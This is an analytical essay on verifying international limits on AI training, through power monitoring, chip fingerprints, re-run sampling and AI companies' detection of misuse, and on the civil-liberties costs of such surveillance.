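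Fitting a probe to every chip would be a lot of work at a site with 100,000 of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether one meter on the building's power supply could detect training instead. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight disguises tested, only an extreme form of one defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings. Over a whole day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

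The disguise also increased the computing power needed to reach the same quality, by 93% to 267% in small experiments. At those rates, a run that would take a thousand H100s a little over three weeks would take six to twelve weeks, giving other checks more time to work.

These results still need a test at a real data centre. Other jobs with a regular rhythm would set off the alarm. The simulated site also devoted 90% of its AI power to a single job, so a small run inside a large data centre might be much harder to notice.

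Data traffic could provide a further check, because chips that train together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices that intercept this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers would still have to design the devices and a reliable way to analyse the data, so there are no error rates yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the traffic instead. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but too little bandwidth to other chips to join a large training run. This is probably easier, since it needs only minor changes to existing technology and inspectors could check the cables instead of interpreting traffic patterns.

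### Re-running a sample of declared training

A developer could also declare its training runs and let inspectors repeat parts of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the plan that many later proposals build on. Software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the model's weights at random moments. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the matching transcripts. They would then repeat parts of the training to check whether it produced those weights. The developer would probably find it very hard to invent a false transcript that led to the right weights.

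Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for 30 days on a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

- At full speed, the run needs about 390 chips, or 0.39% of the total.
- If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one.
- A random check therefore has about a 0.37% chance of finding evidence.
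- Inspectors need about 630 checks a month for a 90% chance of finding it at least once.

A fingerprint taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, so the formula is meant to catch runs that reach about twice the limit. It gives about 1.5 million checks a year for Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips, if each is treated as an H100. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 1,500 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Catching runs ten times as large would take about a tenth as many inspectors.

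The chip software in this plan was only a design, but researchers have since tested ways of checking a transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) used the fact that a model fits data unusually well just after training on it, which lets inspectors check whether it saw the declared data. These methods caught a wide range of false transcripts. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that this kind of test could not reliably detect extra, undeclared data.

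Liu and Sharma's system records a compact fingerprint of the model at every training step and replays about 1% of the steps. It detected nearly all data tampering on a scale likely to affect the model, and slowed training by at most 19% on a model with 2 billion weights. They built it to make scientific results easier to trust. It relies on protected software that they assume a dishonest trainer cannot forge, but a state is more likely than a dishonest scientist to break that protection.

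Honest re-runs of a training job rarely match the original exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how far honest re-runs drift apart and rejected any training that differed by more. Their system, designed for customers who pay another company to train a model, caught every kind of cheating they tested, rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time under fixed settings, and required 14.3% more computing.

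Sampling can work well because a developer who cheats has to pass every check. If 1% of the segments of a training record are false and inspectors re-run 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The developer must not know in advance which segments the inspectors will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a system that picks them using a random number generated only after the developer has committed to the record.

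The 95% figure also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment and that the developer declared every segment, because undeclared work cannot be sampled.

Even with complete records, 1% of a large site's computing is a lot. At half speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so 1% of their work is 16 times the draft treaty's limit. A single run at the limit would be about 0.06% of the year's work, so a sample of 300 segments would have about a 17% chance of catching it. Inspectors would need to sample about 4,700 segments for a 95% chance.

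The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If re-running wrongly rejected 0.5% of honest segments, an honest developer would have a 78% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Su and colleagues found a lower average rate of 0.055% across a wider range of settings, which would still give a 15% chance. Inspectors would have to investigate a failed check, for example by repeating it on other chips, before accusing anyone.

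To detect undeclared work, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining re-running with power meters. Inspectors would estimate how much computing the site had done and check that the declared jobs accounted for it. As in nuclear accounting, the owner could hide work within the margin of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 1% error could hide the work of 1,000 chips.

Inspectors would also need a secure data centre for the re-running. The developer would not want a rival government to see its model, and that government would not trust the developer's computers, so both would have to trust the same site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". The laboratory results justify building a pilot site, but they don't show that the whole system would work between hostile governments.

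### AI companies watching their own users

Companies that run AI models for customers can look for misuse directly because they receive every request, though reading those requests reduces customers' privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish cases in which they have found or banned suspicious accounts.

The largest of these cases involved distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic accused three laboratories of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a single account might have looked ordinary. Anthropic noticed patterns across the accounts, including repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then used metadata from the requests to trace activity to particular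 researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but gave no start dates for any of the three, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

OpenAI's cases mostly concern influence operations, covert attempts by states or their contractors to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake research institute whose website dated from February 2025, about 18 months earlier. Investigators started with social media posts that Russian users had written with ChatGPT and followed them to the institute. Most of the operation did not depend on OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 articles investigators sampled from the website were copies of other people's work.

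People running covert operations have also exposed themselves by using ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. The reports suggested that the operation involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One report described spreading a false obituary of a dissident. That obituary appeared online in August 2023, so the operation had been running for more than two years when OpenAI published the case.

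OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) similarly describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One group gave ChatGPT reports on how the group's social media accounts should avoid detection. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed a Russian operation behind a research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. The Russian operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

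The centre's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of its published research was their own work (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A search for AI-written articles would therefore have missed much of the operation. The Iranian group had seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, and it posted more after the war with the United States began in 2026 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*). It had therefore probably been active for at least seven months before the ban became public.

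These cases show that AI companies can sometimes uncover an operation much larger than the part that uses their product, but someone who gives his internal reports to an American company is not trying hard to hide the operation.

The companies also choose which cases to publish, and their reports don't count the campaigns the companies missed or the innocent users they banned. Anthropic supports export controls and uses its findings to argue for them, which is a reason to want outside confirmation. It does say other companies saw some of the same activity.

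AI companies could measure how many covert campaigns they miss by secretly paying outsiders to run imitation campaigns and counting how many their staff find. They could get a rougher second estimate from the overlap between several companies' lists of suspicious groups, a method called capture-recapture.

A ban may also achieve little. OpenAI reported a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024, and a year later its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operation had returned and was also using other companies' tools to make videos. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says OpenAI has increasingly found groups using several AI models, so each company may see only part of an operation. Anthropic shares technical clues with other laboratories and cloud providers, which should help.

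### Models that anyone can download

In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Few people viewed the posts that OpenAI found, but nothing suggests that the refusal was the reason.

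The Chinese operators also ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. When people run a model this way, no company can check accounts, read requests or ban users. This limits what AI companies can detect, however good their monitoring is.

Some operators still choose models that a company runs, even when they could download one. OpenAI found it ironic that the two Chinese groups had used American AI to criticise American AI, and could not say why they had done so. Monitoring users will continue to catch some people, but it cannot be the main check on a group that has decided to avoid the companies that run models.

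Shavit points out that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights without detection and run it on consumer hardware. Shavit thought policing people's own computers would be unacceptable, and so proposed the checks on training, which have to succeed before the run is finished.

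## Civil liberties costs

Rules that keep inspectors away from people's own computers make cheating easier, so the case for such rules depends on how much surveillance harms people who aren't cheating. The best-documented harm is misuse of the collected data.

### Improper searches

Section 702 targets foreigners abroad, but FBI staff can search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Nextgov reported that the FBI has also admitted improperly searching for people involved in the 2021 attack on the Capitol and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020.

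Many of the improper searches seem to have happened because the FBI's software included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out. The FBI reversed this default in summer 2021, and searches for Americans fell by 93%, from about 3.2 million in the first half of the year to 223,000 in the second, according to staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

Over the next three years the FBI made its staff write down a reason for each search and get approval first. A 2024 law turned most of these policies into legal requirements. It also banned most searches only for evidence of ordinary crime and made the Justice Department audit every search for an American. On a newer count that leaves out repeat searches, the total fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

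Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why the number of searches fell so far after 2022. The department suggested that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline might deter staff from legitimate searches too. Witnesses told the department's inspector general that this could make the FBI miss threats, but DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) acknowledged that they relied mainly on anecdotes. Only 28% of the searches in 2025 returned any data, according to the government fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), so many of the searches that staff skipped would probably have found nothing.

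Auditors judged that 98.66% of searches in the year after the law passed were compliant. At the 2025 volume, that rate would mean about 100 improper searches a year. But the auditors could check only searches the FBI logged. In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that FBI staff were also using a filtering tool that searched the data without the required record, reason or approval.

The Justice Department told the court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025. The Brennan Center, citing press reports of a classified court opinion, says the FBI went on to use a similar tool, as did the NSA and CIA. If so, nobody knows how many searches took place in 2024 or 2025. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, so it has an interest in showing that internal checks fail, but the Justice Department reported the first tool.

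### People wrongly flagged

Police officers who review passenger matches clear most of the mistaken ones without the passenger knowing. The harm is much greater when a reviewer accepts a mistaken match.

In 2004 the FBI searched its fingerprint database for a print that Spanish police had found after the Madrid train bombings. The computer returned the closest candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Examiners declared a match, and the FBI jailed him for two weeks before Spanish police matched the print to someone else. The government later apologised and paid him $2 million. A larger database makes this kind of error more likely. If one innocent person in 20 million has a print close enough to fool an examiner, a database of 40 million people will contain about two such people.

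Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, ended up on the US no-fly list because an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly in 2004. Police at San Francisco airport handcuffed and detained her in 2005. She sued, and the government fought the case until a judge ruled for her in 2014. The agent discovered his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him, about eight years after he made it. Most people on a secret list cannot correct an error this way, because they don't know what the government has recorded about them.

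Companies can punish people too. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the police had cleared him but Google still refused to restore the account. AI companies that ban users for suspicious prompts could make similar mistakes, and they don't publish how many innocent people they ban.

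### Self-censorship

People may also avoid lawful reading or conversation because they think someone is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this effect by comparing the trend in monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after Snowden's first leaks in June 2013. Views had risen to about 3 million a month before the leaks, then fell 27% to about 2.2 million within two months. More than a year later they were still below 2.5 million.

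The timing fits Penney's explanation, but the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. Page views also can't show why people stayed away, or whether they read about the same subject elsewhere.

Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They asked people to rate how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the terms rated riskiest fell after the Snowden leaks. The Boston Marathon bombing is less likely to explain a fall across many countries, though some users may have switched to another search engine.

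Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause than observational studies. She showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State, and reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring their activity online. The reminder made some people less willing to give an opinion they thought was unpopular, especially those who considered the surveillance justified. But the experiment lasted only a few minutes and measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

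Together, the three studies make some self-censorship likely, but they don't show how long it lasts or how much it damages public debate. They also don't show whether it affected terrorists, who are far too few to change a popular website's traffic.

### New uses for collected data

Governments often find new uses for surveillance powers they already have. The 2024 law added international drug trafficking to the purposes of Section 702 and extended the duty to hand over data to other service providers with access to communications equipment. In February 2025, the surveillance court rejected the first application to use the power against drug trafficking because the rules for handling information about Americans were too loose. It approved a revised application in April. The estimated number of targets rose by 30% between 2023 and 2025, according to ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the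 US intelligence agencies, but it had also risen in most years before the change.

The government says it has kept its promise to Congress to apply the wider definition of a provider narrowly. A later government could drop that promise without a new law.

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over new uses of data that agencies can already obtain. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

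The department said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, that it had no plans to conduct any, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Civil liberties groups have asked Congress to stop such purchases, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

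The department's objection to a company veto is reasonable, since elected governments should set these limits. But Anthropic was right that language models remove much of a practical protection. Agencies used to have too few analysts to study everyone whose data they could get, which protected people even where the law did not.

### What the courts require

European courts allow a government to interfere with private life only if the interference is necessary and proportionate. Judges usually consider whether the measure helps achieve a legitimate aim, whether a less intrusive one would work as well, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit. Liberty (2016) relied on a stricter test from a Hungarian case decided that year, in which the European Court of Human Rights required secret surveillance to be strictly necessary for obtaining vital intelligence in an individual operation.

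Weak evidence of benefit matters at every step of a proportionality test. A programme that finds nobody is unsuitable, and one that finds only people whom ordinary warrants would have found is unnecessary. At the final step, judges have to weigh a harm to millions of people against a benefit that nobody has measured.

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk. It did not require reasonable suspicion of a particular person, since bulk interception is partly meant to find unknown threats. Instead it required safeguards from start to finish:

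- An authority independent of the government must approve the interception at the outset.
- Officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage.
- An independent body must supervise the work, and another independent review must be available afterwards.

Britain's old interception system lacked adequate safeguards. A minister approved the warrants, the applications did not list the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval. Liberty notes that 20 warrants covered all of the system's interception at the end of 2014. One GCHQ programme collected webcam images from 1.8 million Yahoo users in six months, and about 7% of the images were intimate or explicit.

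In assessing the benefits of bulk interception, the judges relied partly on Anderson's conclusion that no alternative could replace it. They did not ask for a detection rate or evidence about targets who were trying to hide. So the necessity test was easier to pass than it sounds, and most of the protection now depends on the safeguards and the people who enforce them. The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in 2020, allowing governments to order general retention of phone and internet records only for a limited time and only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable.

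American courts ask whether a search is reasonable. Three appeals courts have held that the government needs no warrant to collect Americans' messages with foreign targets. In a decision released in January 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that the government generally does need a warrant to search those messages later for information about an American.

### Who is left to check

In January 2025 the White House dismissed three of the four members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025). Felten and LeBlanc sued. In May a judge ruled for them, reasoning that at-will dismissal conflicts with the board's design as a nonpartisan expert body (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). An appeals court suspended the ruling on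 1 July (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

The board needs three members for a quorum and has one. Its staff can still publish under a policy the full board adopted in 2024. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc said the board could not issue its long-running study of facial recognition at airports. Nobody voted on the favourable 2026 report on Section 702, which a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union called the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties.

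PCLOB's staff still criticise agencies. Its *Events and Press* describes a recent report that found the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity. But members whom a president can dismiss are less free to publish bad news than the members who exposed the phone programme's weak record in 2014. An AI inspectorate would face the same pressure if the government it reported on could fire its leaders.

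### How many people each kind of AI monitoring touches

Monitoring for AI need not resemble a phone records programme. The table ranks four kinds by how many uninvolved people they touch.

| What inspectors monitor | Whose data they need | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and large sites | Chip and server makers, dealers and data-centre owners | Purchases, deliveries, building plans |
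| Cloud customers | Businesses and laboratories that rent many chips | Identity, owners, payments, amount of computing |
| Electricity use, to find small sites | About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States | Working hours and the use of heavy equipment |
| Individual prompts | Hundreds of millions of people | Health, work, relationships, politics |

The ranking depends on where a treaty sets its limits. A training run at the draft treaty's limit takes about 560,000 H100 chip-hours, which would cost more than $1 million at a rental price of around $2 an hour, so a cloud company could check only its largest customers. But to catch a violator who splits the job among hundreds of accounts, the company would have to check smaller customers too. Lower limits on chips would similarly push inspectors from large data centres towards ordinary businesses, and eventually towards homes.

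In 2018 a US appeals court held that a city's collection of household electricity readings every 15 minutes was a search under the Constitution, because the readings show what happens inside a home. It found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its grid, but warned that its conclusion might change if police could easily obtain the data. Inspectors searching meter readings for hidden chips would be much closer to police use than to running a grid.

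Monitoring prompts is the worst case for both privacy and precision. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If software wrongly flagged one innocent prompt in 10,000, reviewers would have 250,000 to read every day. If 25 prompts a day came from real targets and the software caught 90% of them, fewer than one flag in 10,000 would be correct. Companies can flag targets more precisely by combining evidence across accounts, as Anthropic did with the Chinese laboratories, but this means analysing the behaviour of innocent users too.

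### Checks that reveal less

Engineers can design some checks to answer one question and reveal little else. The power meters described in the previous section detected most disguised training in small tests and simulations, and they would not give an inspector any prompts, code or customer names.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method that lets a developer convince an inspector that it did a calculation correctly, without showing the inspector the data or the weights. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had produced a given answer. Proving that training was done correctly is harder. Another 2024 system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a model with only 10 million weights, so a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. The proof also covers only the calculation the developer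 declares, so it can't reveal a second, secret run.

In 2024 Anthropic published Clio, a system for analysing prompts. Claude summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and human analysts see only groups above a minimum size. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Clio can find repetitive campaigns, but because the minimum size protects individuals' privacy, it would probably miss a careful violator working alone, such as one person asking unusual questions from an ordinary account.

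Apple's experience shows that narrow checks also risk being put to new uses. In 2021 it announced software that would compare photographs on people's phones with a database of known child abuse images, and alert Apple only after about 30 matches. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. Within weeks, researchers had made harmless-looking images that the software treated as matches. Critics also pointed out that a government could demand that other pictures be added to the database. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

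### Whether catastrophic risk justifies more intrusion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for extreme surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that if some future technology let a small group destroy civilisation, ordinary policing would not be enough, because it would have to stop every attempt. He described a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He did not recommend building the system now and stressed that it could make tyranny worse, but he thought it might be better than extinction.

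The argument has force even when the probability of disaster is small. Suppose secret AI projects create a one in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a billion people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives a year, so a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save an expected 10,000 lives a year. Many people would accept some loss of privacy for that reduction in risk.

But the calculation depends on which projects the programme would stop. Suppose 99% of the risk comes from organisations that run their own models on their own chips. Reading everyone's prompts wouldn't reduce that risk. If it removed a tenth of the remaining 1%, it would save 100 expected lives a year, with the same loss of privacy for hundreds of millions of users. Chip tracking would affect far fewer people and could reduce the larger share of the risk. A huge danger therefore justifies more spending,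 but only on checks that would work against people determined to hide their projects.

Defenders of wider monitoring can answer that some dangerous people are careless. Zazi emailed an address that the NSA was watching, and a user linked to Chinese law enforcement gave ChatGPT his internal reports. If a careless person could cause a catastrophe with a chatbot's help, for instance by making a biological weapon, monitoring prompts on that subject might prevent it even if skilled groups evaded it. This is a good argument for narrow monitoring by the companies that run the models, which already receive the prompts, but a much weaker one for giving governments the whole archive of prompts, because staff could search it for political opponents long after the danger had passed.
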